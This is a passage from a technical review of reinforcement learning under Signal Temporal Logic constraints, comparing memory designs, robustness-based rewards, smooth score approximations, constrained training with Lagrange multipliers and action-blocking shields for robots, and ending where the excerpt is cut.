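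A longer history gives the policy the information it needs, but the reward must also favour the right behaviour. Whether a rollout satisfies the formula is known only at its end, whereas Q-learning, the algorithm in this study, needs a reward at every step. Aksaray and colleagues therefore score each three-sample window separately. For an "always" rule, a failed window incurs a penalty of 1 and a successful one almost none. They prove a bound on how much this substitution can reduce the policy's probability of satisfying the formula. In the patrol task, that probability should be at most log(13)/50, or about 5 percentage points, below the best achievable.

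The proof seems to contain an error. It assumes that the policy with the highest expected total also has the highest expected logarithm of the total, which need not be true. Suppose policy X fails one of the 13 windows in every rollout, while policy Y fails all 13 in a tenth of its rollouts and none in the others. The expected cost is 1 for X and 1.3 for Y, so the algorithm ranks X above Y, even though X never satisfies the formula and Y satisfies it in 90 percent of its rollouts.

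The test results also look surprising given the bound. The policy trained in this way satisfied the patrol formula in 73 percent of 500 rollouts, while one trained on robustness satisfied it in 94 percent. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to the first policy learning slowly, since robustness gives partial credit for near misses. That may well explain most of the difference, but the reward itself could also be a cause.

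### Flags and counters for part of the language

A full history contains much that the formula never uses. To decide whether the robot has visited region A in the last three samples, the policy only needs to know how long ago the last visit was. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, therefore replace the history with one flag for each inner "eventually" or "always". Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use whole-number counters for the same purpose. For a window of T steps, the counters work as follows:

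- For "eventually[0,T] φ", the counter jumps to T + 1 whenever φ holds and otherwise drops by one, down to 0. The last T + 1 samples satisfy the formula if the counter is above 0.
- For "always[0,T] φ", the counter rises by one whenever φ holds, up to T + 1, and otherwise returns to 0. The last T + 1 samples satisfy the formula if the counter is at T + 1.

The speed rule with a deadline of two steps means the same as "always eventually[0,2] (speed ≤ 4)", so one counter is enough. Here it is for traces A and B from the first section:

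| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in trace A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Counter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed in trace B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Counter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In trace A the counter never reaches 0, so the trace obeys the rule. In trace B it reaches 0 at the fourth sample, which breaks the rule. Because the counter recovers afterwards, Kalagarla and colleagues add a flag for the overall verdict. The flag has no value until the first window is complete. For an outer "always", it then stays at 1 as long as every window passes and drops to 0 permanently when one fails.

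This approach restricts the specification language. The formula must have an "always" or "eventually" on the outside. Inside, it may join several "always" and "eventually" conditions with "and" and "or", but each of these conditions may refer only to the current state. Kalagarla and colleagues also require all the inner windows to have the same length. The counters track windows that end at the present, so windows of different lengths would start at different times, and the "and" would wrongly combine their results.

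Several safety templates fall outside this fragment. The hazard-response template, "always (distance < d → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ q))", doesn't fit because its premise applies only to the start of the window. The speed rule fits only because its premise is the negation of the required response. The stricter excursion template with a hold time has one more temporal operator than the fragment allows.

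The savings are large within the fragment. Venkataraman and colleagues used 10,000 training episodes to train policies for the patrol task on 36 cells, with a deadline of h steps for each region. The history counts below include only paths the robot can follow.

| Deadline h | States with flags | States with histories | Training time with flags | Training time with histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
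| 2 | 324 | 1,936 | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 900 | 115,600 | 18 minutes | 290 minutes |
| 5 | 1,296 | 902,500 | 24 minutes | array too large |

The policies with flags satisfied the formula in 68, 82 and 84 percent of test rollouts for deadlines of 2, 4 and 5. The increase is weak evidence about the method, since a longer deadline is easier to meet. Venkataraman and colleagues use the same sum of window scores as Aksaray and colleagues, and their error bound has the same flaw.

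Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the flaw by using the verdict flag. They add a quantity that is 1 at the last step if the flag is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its expected total equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The problem becomes a constrained MDP in which the policy minimises another cost, such as fuel, while keeping this probability above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is achievable, their algorithm can find a policy that comes arbitrarily close to meeting it and to the lowest cost at which it can be met.

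The best policy for such a problem may have to act at random. With a threshold of 90 percent, it could obey the rule in nine rollouts out of ten and violate it in the tenth to save fuel. An engineer who wants the rule obeyed whenever possible should set the threshold near the highest achievable value.

Even a small memory makes exploration harder, because the policy has to try each action in each cell for every value of the flags. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks With Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that learning from made-up experiences substantially reduces the number of trials needed. The algorithm can generate these experiences because the update rule for the flags is known. If the robot moves from one cell to the next while a counter stands at 3, the algorithm can work out what the same move would have meant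 at 1 or 2 and learn from all three cases.

### A timer on a 100-cell grid

The hazard rule doesn't fit the fragment, but an engineer can still build a small memory for it. Suppose a robot on a grid of 100 cells can move up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and its moves never fail. After passing a hazard, it must reach a refuge within nine steps:

always ( hazard → eventually[0,9] refuge )

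The window spans ten samples, including the one at the hazard. A history of ten samples has 100 possible starting cells and five possible moves at each of nine steps, so there are up to 100 × 5⁹ = 195,312,500 histories. (Walls rule out some of them.)

A timer needs only eleven values: "nothing pending", nine counts of the samples used so far, and "violated". Combining these with the cell gives 1,100 states. A table with one four-byte number for each state-action pair takes 22 kilobytes with the timer and up to 3.9 gigabytes with histories. A neural network doesn't need a table entry for every history, but it still has to learn which parts of its longer input matter.

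One timer is enough here because a single visit to a refuge meets all open deadlines. If the robot passes another hazard while the timer is running, the new deadline is later than the old one, so the policy doesn't need to track it.

A hold time defeats the single timer. Suppose the robot must also remain in the refuge for five samples:

always ( hazard → eventually[0,9] always[0,4] refuge )

A robot in the refuge ten steps after the hazard can still satisfy the formula by staying there if it arrived at step 9, but not if it arrived at step 10. The cell and the time since the hazard are the same in both cases, so the policy needs another counter for the length of the current stay. If no cell is both a hazard and a refuge, the two counters have 47 possible combinations, which gives up to 4,700 states.

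Windows that begin later need still more memory. Suppose the robot must visit the refuge between five and nine steps after a hazard, and hazards occur at steps 0 and 3. A visit at step 6 satisfies the rule for the first hazard but comes too early for the second, which requires a visit between steps 8 and 12. If the timer resets at step 6, the second deadline is lost, but if it keeps running, it signals a violation after step 9 even though the robot met the first deadline.

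The memory therefore has to track several hazards separately. In the extreme case, the response must come exactly nine steps later, so the memory must record whether each of the last nine samples contained a hazard. This gives at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns, or 51,200 states before adding a value for "violated". The number of states is far smaller than the number of histories, but it doubles with every step added to the delay.

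### The deadline determines the size of the memory

For the original hazard rule with a deadline of s steps, the timer has s + 2 values and there are up to 100 × 5^s histories. If new recordings raise the estimate of s from 9 to 10, the timer version grows from 1,100 to 1,200 states, while the maximum number of histories grows from 195 million to 977 million. The estimate of a timing parameter therefore also affects the size of the learning problem. Magnitude parameters don't change the size, because they only change which samples start or stop the timer.

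A higher sampling rate also increases the memory needed to satisfy the same rule. A deadline of 0.9 seconds is nine steps at 10 samples per second and 90 steps at 100, so the timer needs 92 values instead of 11. The bound on the number of histories rises to a 65-digit number.

The choice between equally tight rules also affects how much memory the policy needs. The speed recording in the second section gave five such rules, with deadlines of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps, and their timers need 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 values respectively. Choosing a low threshold with a long deadline therefore makes the learning problem larger.

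Changing the deadline can make a trained policy obsolete. If the timer counts up, "two steps used" leaves no time for another delay under one deadline and plenty under another. Counting down reduces the problem, because "two steps left" means nearly the same thing whatever the deadline was. An engineer who expects the deadline estimate to change could give the timer enough values for the longest plausible deadline from the start. The policy would still need some retraining, but its inputs would stay the same.

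### Translating the formula into an automaton with clocks

Designing a separate memory for every formula is laborious and easy to get wrong. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) automates the design for all of STL by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of locations as observations arrive. The automaton has a clock and can split into copies when several conditions must all hold. The formula is satisfied only if every copy succeeds.

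In their example, a robot must eventually settle in a region between positions 3 and 5. After that, it may leave the region but must be back within one time unit each time:

eventually always ( outside → eventually[0,1] inside )

The policy has an extra action, which it uses to declare when the settled phase begins. From then on, the automaton watches for departures. The memory is a list of entries, each with its own clock reading and a share of a total weight of 1:

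1. At the start of the settled phase, one entry has all the weight and is in the location "watching".
2. When the robot leaves the region, half of the watching weight stays there and the other half moves to a new entry whose clock starts at 0.
3. If the robot returns in time, the weight in the new entry moves to "met". Otherwise it moves to "missed" and can never leave.
4. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the weight in "watching" and "met".

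Positions within 0.5 of the edge count as partly inside and partly outside. At 3.1, for example, 60 percent of the weight behaves as if the robot were inside and 40 percent as if it had left. The run that Bozkurt and colleagues work through looks like this, with the clock readings in brackets:

| Position | Watching | Deadline running | Met | Missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (settled phase begins) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
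| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 (clock 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 (clock 0.9), 0.2 (clock 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the older clock is at 1.2, so the 0.1 still pending there has missed its deadline. The robot loses reward for lingering near the edge of the region, even though its last three positions are all inside the region or on its edge. This penalty encourages it to keep a margin.

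With the equal split, the reward gives the policy little reason to meet deadlines late in a rollout, even though a single missed deadline violates an "always" formula. Each sample clearly outside the region halves the weight in "watching", so only 1/1,024 is left after ten such samples. If the robot meets those ten deadlines and then misses all later ones, it loses less than a thousandth of the total weight.

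This also weakens the guarantee. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected total reward reaches the maximum of 1. But weight in an entry with a running clock earns no reward, so a policy that ever starts a deadline stays below 1, even if it meets every deadline. A total below 1 is also not a probability of satisfaction, because a missed deadline with little weight hardly changes it.

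#### The limit of 50 entries

The list can grow without bound, because the time between observations can be any real number and every new deadline needs its own clock reading. Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list at 50 entries in their tests and treat any entry that doesn't fit as a missed deadline. This is cautious because an overflow can lower the policy's reward but can never cause a violation to go undetected.

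Whether 50 entries are enough depends on the deadline and on whether the program removes finished entries, which Bozkurt and colleagues mention as a possible improvement. The deadline in the tests is 30 steps, so only about 30 deadlines can be open at once, and the list is long enough with removal. Without removal, about 50 samples in places that start a deadline would fill the list, and an episode has up to 500 steps. With a deadline of 100 steps, the list could overflow even with removal.

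#### Tests against stacked histories and recurrent networks

The five simulated test environments are a cart that balances a pole, three robot arms and a robot hand. In each, the formula concerns one horizontal position x, rescaled to a common range. The policy must first bring x above 3 and later below −3, and keep it between −6 and 6 throughout. In the full version of the task, whenever x is above 3 or below −3, it must also return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps.

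Bozkurt and colleagues compared their automaton-based policies with policies that see the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and with a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. All methods used the same learning algorithm, 400,000 training steps and five runs per environment. The automaton-based policies quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 without the deadline, and did better than the others in every environment except one of the robot arms. With the deadline, they stayed at or near the best possible rate while the others got much worse.

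The cause of this difference is less clear, because the comparison changes both the memory and the reward. The automaton-based policies learned from the automaton's reward, while the others learned from robustness. Missing information cannot explain the poor results with a history of 500 values, since that history covers a whole episode and contains everything the formula depends on. The network may have struggled to use such a long input.

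A simpler memory might have worked as well. Returning to the middle meets every open deadline at once, so one timer can track the 30-step rule. This memory would need 94 values, with 31 timer values for each of the three stages of progress and one value for "violated". The tests show that a memory built from the formula can work much better than raw history, but they don't show that this task needs a list of clocks.

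#### Writing the automaton by hand

Automatic translation can also produce large automata that are hard to read. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) therefore lets the designer draw a small reward machine and use short STL formulas as the events that move it from one location to another. In the paper's driving example, one event is "too close to the car ahead at every step from 0 to 10". The paper uses formulas with a horizon of 100 steps only to evaluate the policy.

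In a task where an agent must fetch a key and then open a door, the machine records whether the agent has the key. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents needed an average of 27 steps with the machine and 926 without it. Part of this difference probably comes from the machine's extra reward for picking up the key.

Short events reduce the memory problem but don't remove it. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest giving the policy the robustness of each event over the most recent window. For the driving event, this is the margin at the least dangerous sample in the window, which can be the same whether the car has been too close for two steps or nine. The policy therefore still lacks the information to predict how soon the event will occur, which a counter would provide.

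### Replacing the formula with a tube

The repairs so far all record something about the past. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead give the policy only the time since the start of the rollout. Before training, they choose a spatiotemporal tube, a region of permitted states for each moment, such that every trace inside it satisfies the formula. The policy then receives a reward for staying near the middle of the tube. Whether the system is inside it depends only on the current state and time, so the Markov assumption holds again.

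Adding the time to a neural network policy takes only one more input, but adding it to a table can require more states than a timer does. On the 100-cell grid with 500-step episodes, the table would need 50,000 states with the time, compared with 1,100 with the timer.

The title's claim to cover the full class of STL is right in a narrow sense. If some trace satisfies a formula with a positive margin, every trace inside a thin enough tube around it also satisfies the formula. But the formula may also permit many traces outside the tube, and the policy learns to avoid them.

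A tube can exclude many recordings that satisfy the speed rule. Call a sample fast if the speed is above 4. In a recording of seven samples, 81 patterns never have more than two fast samples in a row. A tube can only set a range of speeds for each moment in advance, so to rule out three fast samples in a row, it must impose a limit of 4 at one sample in every three, for example the third and the sixth. This leaves 2⁵ = 32 patterns, because the tube fixes when the driver must slow down, while the formula leaves that choice to the driver. The tube allows a smaller share of the permitted patterns as the recording gets longer.

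A tube chosen in advance is most restrictive for rules about unpredictable events. Suppose a robot must slow down within nine steps whenever a person comes near. A fixed tube for the robot's speed cannot depend on when the person appears, so it has to slow the robot at least once in every ten samples, even in an empty building. With a timer, the robot would slow down only when someone is there.

The tests by Jagabathula and colleagues avoid this difficulty. They use a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a spacecraft, and all three formulas refer to fixed times, such as "be in the first region from 15 to 20 seconds". None contains nested temporal operators or a response to an event during the run. The spacecraft formula does allow the craft to pass through either of two side-by-side regions. A single box around both would include the gap between them, so the tube has to pass through just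 one. If a disturbance pushed the craft towards the other region, the policy would steer it back, although the formula accepts either.

The formula holds whenever the cart stays in its tube, but the policy isn't guaranteed to keep it there. The cart left the tube briefly between 10 and 12 seconds, just when the formula required it to be between positions 4 and 5. Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily violate the formula, so one has to check the formula on the trace. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's return to the tube as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the edge of a tube, but they acknowledge that even a short excursion could cause a collision.

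For box-shaped tubes, the reward can also be positive outside the tube, because it adds the margins for each dimension. With equal weights, a margin of 3 in one dimension and −1 in another gives a reward of 2. The reward for round tubes uses a single distance from the centre, so it doesn't have this problem.

### The repairs compared

The memory column refers to the rule "always (hazard → eventually[0,9] refuge)" on the 100-cell grid.

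| Repair | Part of STL covered | Memory for the grid rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history (Aksaray and colleagues) | Formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually"; other bounded formulas if the history covers the whole horizon | Up to 195 million histories | Enough information to decide the formula; the published bound on the policy's performance appears to be wrong |
| Flags or counters (Venkataraman and colleagues; Kalagarla and colleagues) | An outer "always" or "eventually" around simple windows that start at the present | 1,100 states, with a timer built for this rule | With the method of Kalagarla and colleagues, cost and satisfaction probability arbitrarily close to the target, if any policy can reach it |
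| Automaton with clocks (Bozkurt and colleagues) | All of STL, as long as the list doesn't overflow | A list with up to nine open deadlines | Satisfaction with probability 1, but only if the total reward is exactly 1 |
| Tube and clock time (Jagabathula and colleagues) | Any formula that can be satisfied with a margin, but only one preselected set of traces | 100 states for each time step | The formula holds if the rollout stays in the tube, which the policy may fail to do |

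## Turning a formula into a reward, a cost or a filter on actions

If the policy can observe everything the formula depends on, for example through a timer for each open deadline, the designer can use the formula's robustness as a reward, count its violations as a cost with a limit, or install a filter that changes any action that would break the rule. A reward only encourages compliance. A cost limits how often the trained policy breaks the rule on average, and a filter applies at every step, including during training.

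### Robustness as a reward

Engineers usually write reward functions by hand. *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) reports that this often takes long hours of trial and error. Robustness can serve as the reward instead, because anyone who has the formula can compute it.

The simplest version scores the whole rollout and gives the policy the result at the end. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that this score affects all states in the rollout equally. If a car speeds once in 500 steps, the score counts just as much against the other 499 actions. They instead cut the rollout into short segments. For a formula "always φ", the reward at each step is the robustness of φ from that step to the end of its segment.

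They tested this on a cart that balances a pole. The usual reward is 1 for every step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Policies trained on it typically let the cart drift, since the episode ends before the cart leaves the permitted range. The new formula requires the pole to stay within 2° of upright, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed to always eventually fall below 0.01. A policy trained on this formula balanced the pole for longer early in training. But the formula also has tighter limits and gives partial credit, so it's unclear how much the temporal operators contributed.

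The segments also change the meaning of the formula. "Eventually" had no deadline, but with segments of 15 steps the cart must slow down within 14 steps to earn the reward, and at the last step of a segment it must already be slow. The segment length therefore acts as a timing parameter that is not in the formula. Singh and Saha instead define a new quantitative semantics for STL, designed to produce rewards in real time.

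### Why one sample gets all the attention

Take the rule "always (speed ≤ 4)" and a rollout with speeds 3, 5, 6, 5. The margins are 1, −1, −2 and −1, so the robustness is −2. If the policy learns to lower both speeds of 5 to 4, the robustness stays at −2, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that the policy has improved. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) calls this problem locality and distinguishes it from masking, in which one part of a formula hides the others. If a second clause has a margin of −3, lowering the speed cannot raise the robustness of the conjunction until that margin improves.

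The exact minimum is most directly a problem for methods that differentiate the robustness score, because its derivative is zero for every sample except the worst one. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta train one pair of networks to predict how the system moves, then improve the policy on this learned model. They use the model to compute how each action changes the predicted robustness. To avoid the zero derivatives, they use a differentiable form of robustness instead of the exact minimum.

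A common smooth replacement for the minimum of m margins y₁, …, y_m is

softmin = −(1/k) ln( e^(−k y₁) + … + e^(−k y_m) )

where a larger k gives a sharper result. Its derivative with respect to one margin is that margin's share of the sum inside the logarithm. The table shows these shares for the four speeds.

| Speed | Margin | Share with exact minimum | Share with k = 1 | Share with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
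| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | under 0.00001 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | −2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.00005 |

With k = 1, the policy gets credit for lowering either speed of 5. With k = 10, the smooth score is still differentiable but almost as one-sided as the exact score.

A small k has a price, which follows from a short calculation. Let y be the true minimum. Each term in the sum is at most e^(−ky), and one term equals it, so the sum lies between e^(−ky) and m·e^(−ky). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −k gives

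y − ln(m)/k ≤ softmin ≤ y

For m = 100 samples and k = 10, the error can reach ln(100)/10 ≈ 0.46. Reducing that maximum to 0.01 would require a k of about 460, which would again give the worst sample nearly all the weight.

The error in the minimum is cautious, since the smooth score is never higher than the true one. For the maximum, the signs are reversed:

softmax = (1/k) ln( e^(k y₁) + … + e^(k y_m) )

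The smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(m)/k, so a violating trace can receive a positive score. Suppose the rule is "eventually[0,99] (speed ≤ 4)" and the car drives at a steady 4.3 for all 100 samples. The true robustness is −0.3, but the smooth score with k = 10 is −0.3 + 0.46 = 0.16, so the reward counts the rollout as a success.

If "not" applies only to single comparisons in a formula, each layer of "or" or "eventually" can raise the smooth score by at most ln(m)/k, where m is the number of options in that layer, while "and" and "always" can only lower it. For "always eventually[0,2] (speed ≤ 4)" and k = 10, a smooth score above ln(3)/10 ≈ 0.11 therefore proves that the rollout satisfies the rule. It is even easier to use the smooth score only for learning and check the rollout afterwards with the exact robustness.

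#### Smooth scores with proofs

Software errors can also cause wrong scores. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) defines the smooth operators above in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generates the executable code from those definitions. The software covers nested operators and "until", and accepts samples at irregular times.

Isabelle verifies two theorems. The first is that the score is sound in the limit as 1/k goes to 0, meaning that a positive score implies the formula is satisfied and a negative score implies it is violated. The second is that the computed derivative is correct for any positive 1/k. A learning algorithm would use a positive 1/k, so it would get the correct derivative of a score that can still have the wrong sign.

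The printed definition of "always" also mixes time with signal values. It compares the margin at each sample with the time since the window opened, so a violation of depth 2 counts only as −0.5 if it happens 0.5 seconds into the window. A violation at the first sample counts as 0, which is consistent with the soundness theorem because the theorem does not cover a score of 0. A policy would get almost no feedback for correcting such early violations.

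Chevallier and colleagues demonstrate the software on a robot that fetches medicine, takes it to a patient's bed and returns to its dock within 50 seconds. After 500 optimisation steps, the path avoids the furniture and satisfies the formula. But the optimiser adjusts the 50 points of one path directly, which is easier than training a policy that must react to disturbances.

#### Smooth and exact at once

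A score for "and" can be smooth and always have the correct sign. Uzun and Açıkmeşe define one with two cases. If all margins are positive, the score is their geometric mean. Otherwise, it is minus the root mean square of the margins, with positive ones counted as zero. Both cases include a small correction that makes the transition between them smooth. For the margins 1, −1, −2 and −1, the score is about −1.22 and the derivatives are 0, 0.20, 0.41 and 0.20, so all three speeding samples affect the gradient.

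The score no longer measures a margin, though. A single violation of depth 1 among 100 samples scores only about −0.1, because the mean spreads it over the whole trace. Uzun and Açıkmeşe use the score to plan trajectories with a known model. How well it works as a reward for a learned policy is not yet known.

They also point out that no choice of score at the samples can account for what happens between them. A trajectory can satisfy an "always" rule at every sample but violate it in between, and an "eventually" rule can look violated because the event happened between two samples. Their planner therefore evaluates the rule in continuous time, which requires a model of what the system does between samples.

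### A high average with many violations

Reinforcement learning maximises an expected value, and high average robustness doesn't mean that violations are rare. Bozkurt and colleagues decided against maximising expected robustness because a policy can score well by being very robust in a few rollouts and often violating the formula in the rest.

Suppose policy X satisfies the speed rule in every rollout with a margin of 0.5. Policy Y has a margin of 3 in 60 percent of its rollouts and −1 in the other 40 percent. Y's average margin is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, so the learning algorithm selects Y over X.

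If robustness has a known maximum R, its average puts an upper bound on the share of rollouts that violate the rule. Violating rollouts have robustness below 0 and the others have at most R, so an average of A implies that the share of violating rollouts is below 1 − A/R. For example, if the speed limit is 4 and speeds cannot be negative, R is 4. Policy Y's average of 1.4 then implies only that it breaks the rule in fewer than 65 percent of rollouts.

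Capping each rollout's score at 0.5 helps, because policy X still averages 0.5 but Y drops to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1. The cap also makes the bound useful, since an average of 0.49 now limits violations to 2 percent of rollouts. Designers usually want to remove the incentive to go far beyond compliance if the policy also has a task to perform, and the cap does this. It has to apply to the score of the whole rollout, because the sum of many capped step rewards can again be high despite a violation.

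### A reward that tightens over time

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy feedback at every step by gradually tightening what they expect of it. One of their tasks requires a robot to stay within 2 units of a point from step 900 to step 1,300. The reward at time t is

reward = w(t) − distance to the point

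where w(t) is the width of a funnel that shrinks exponentially to 2 by step 900. If the width starts at 36 and approaches 0.5 in the long run, it is 7.8 at step 450. The reward is positive while the robot is inside the funnel.

The method covers "always" and "eventually" over fixed time intervals, "eventually always", and combinations of these joined by "and". It does not cover rules of the form "whenever this happens, respond within s steps". Saxena and colleagues state that their results are empirical and have no formal guarantees.

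In their tests, the robot learned the task with the funnel and failed without it. That is surprising, because the width depends only on time. If all episodes have the same length, w(t) adds the same total to every policy's reward, so the best policy is the same with or without the funnel. The benefit must come from the learning process, for example from a better scale of rewards, or from episodes that end early. (When several time intervals overlap, the method takes the minimum of several such rewards, and the widths do influence the best policy.)

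Saxena and colleagues also compared their funnel method with the flag method of Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler on the rule "stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps". Both policies satisfied the rule, and both took just under four hours of computing time. The funnel policy reached a robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1, and the flag policy reached 0.102. The flag method rewards satisfying the rule, not the size of the margin, so the comparison mainly shows that each policy learned what its reward measured.

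### When a wrong threshold changes nothing

Raising p in "always (speed ≤ p)" adds the same amount to every rollout's robustness, so overestimating p by 0.9 doesn't change the ranking of policies. This remains true if the designer adds a second reward for covering distance. The weights of the two rewards then determine how fast the car drives, and the estimate of p has no effect.

The funnel reward behaves the same way when its intervals don't overlap. The best policy heads for the point immediately and depends only on when one task switches to the next, not on the radius of 2 or the starting step of 900.

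A threshold matters again if the designer caps the score. With a cap of 0.5, the reward stops rising once the top speed falls to p − 0.5, so an error of 0.9 in p shifts that speed by 0.9. The threshold also matters if the formula has several parts. For "always (speed ≤ p and distance ≥ d)", raising p increases the speed margin, so the distance margin sets the score more often, and the policy tends to keep a greater distance at a higher speed. An error in a response rule's deadline usually matters too, because it changes which samples the maximum is taken over.

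### Violations as a cost with a limit

If the policy has another objective, such as saving fuel, a constrained MDP keeps that objective separate from the rule. In *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) maximise the expected task reward J(π) while keeping a second expected total, C(π), at or above a threshold l. For an "always" formula, each window of recent samples adds −1 to C if it violates the formula inside "always" and practically 0 if it satisfies it.

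Standard deep learning algorithms don't handle such conditions directly. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore combine the two totals with a weight κ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternate between two updates:

1. Adjust the policy to increase J(π) + κ C(π).
2. Set κ to max( 0, κ − η (C(π) − l) ), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the limit l is −40 and the current policy has C = −60. The bracket is −20, so κ rises by 20η and the next policy update gives violations more weight. Once C rises above −40, κ falls and the task reward counts for more again. The algorithm thus searches for the penalty that a designer would have to guess when writing an ordinary reward.

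The test task is a two-wheeled robot that must visit two regions in every window of 100 steps, in rollouts of 1,000 steps, while using little energy. Training on both objectives from the start worked poorly, because the robot rarely satisfied the formula and so had few good examples to learn from. Ikemoto and Ushio had more success when they trained on the formula alone for the first 300,000 of 600,000 steps. For a second formula, which requires the robot to stay in one of the regions for a while, training without this first phase never reached the limit.

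Training failed with DDPG, which estimates future rewards with one network, but succeeded with TD3 and SAC, which use two networks and take the lower estimate. If the estimate of C is too optimistic, the algorithm treats the policy as meeting the limit when it doesn't. Researchers have since also applied the TD3 version to formulas with unknown parameters.

#### What the limit guarantees

The condition limits an expected number, whereas a safety engineer usually wants to know the probability of any violation. Let N be the number of violating windows in a rollout. N is at least 1 whenever there is a violation, so

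probability of any violation ≤ E[N]

If the limit on E[N], the expected number of violating windows per rollout, is 0.05, at most 5 percent of rollouts contain a violation. A limit of 1 or more does not bound this percentage, because a policy could meet it while violating the rule exactly once in every rollout. A policy with 100 violating windows in 1 percent of its rollouts and none in the rest also has an E[N] of 1.

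The limit of −40 is much too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that fails every window totals about −100, so the limit permits roughly 40 percent of the possible penalty. Part of this allowance is necessary, because the count begins before the robot has had time to reach both regions. But discounting also gives late violations almost no weight. A policy that satisfies every window up to step 500 and none afterwards loses only about 0.65 points over the entire second half.

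Discounting weakens the inequality in general. A violation at step t has a weight of only 0.99^t, which is about 0.00004 at step 1,000. The limit would have to be even smaller to rule out violations that late with any confidence. The verdict flag of Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo avoids both problems because it measures the probability of satisfaction directly, but its less frequent feedback makes learning harder.

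None of this applies while the policy is still learning. The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, and in these tests it reacts slowly. The step size is 0.00001, and the optimiser usually moves a value by about one step size per update, so κ needs on the order of 100,000 updates to rise by 1. At 1,000 steps per rollout, that takes about 100 rollouts, and the robot may break the rule in each of them.

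#### How a wrong parameter changes the behaviour

A cost for violations makes the policy sensitive to the exact threshold. Under a limit of 4, speeds of 1 and 3.9 incur the same cost, so a policy that earns more reward by going faster will settle just below the estimated limit, whether or not that limit is safe. Similarly, if the formula sets a deadline for slowing down, such a policy will keep speeding until the last step that the deadline permits.

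An estimate that is too strict reduces performance. If it is so strict that no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier κ keeps rising until the task reward no longer matters. A κ that never levels off is therefore a sign that the formula may be wrong, though slow learning can also keep κ rising.

### Blocking actions that would break the rule

A filter, often called a shield, sits between the policy and the system. The policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. Since the filter is active from the first step, the policy can explore without breaking the rule, as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

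The filter has to block actions that make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car can change its speed by at most 1 per step and must return to 4 or less within two steps of exceeding 4. It has just reached 5. If it accelerates to 6, it still has one step left before the deadline, but it can only brake to 5 in that step. The filter must therefore block the acceleration, even though the trace would still comply at 6.

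Barrier functions are a way to do this for continuous actions. A barrier function b is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter permits only actions that keep b from shrinking too fast. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the condition is

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) b(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. For a speed limit of 4, b could be 4 minus the speed. If α is 0.5 and the car drives at 2, its next speed may be at most 3, the one after that at most 3.5, and so on. The car can approach the limit but never cross it.

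#### A filter for timed visits

A fixed safe region isn't enough for deadlines. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a barrier function that measures spare time. For a robot that must reach a moving charging station, it is

b = time left − worst-case distance / guaranteed speed

Suppose the station is 30 units away and can move by up to 0.2 per step, and 60 steps remain. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42. If the robot's top speed is 1 and a disturbance can slow it by 0.1, its guaranteed speed is 0.9 and the trip takes 46.7 steps. That leaves 13.3 spare steps, which the robot can use for its actual task. With several targets, the program first finds an order in which the robot can reach all of them in time, and then monitors the deadline with the least time to spare.

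At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction to the policy's action that keeps b from shrinking too fast. If the robot has plenty of time, the correction is zero.

The method relies on strong assumptions:

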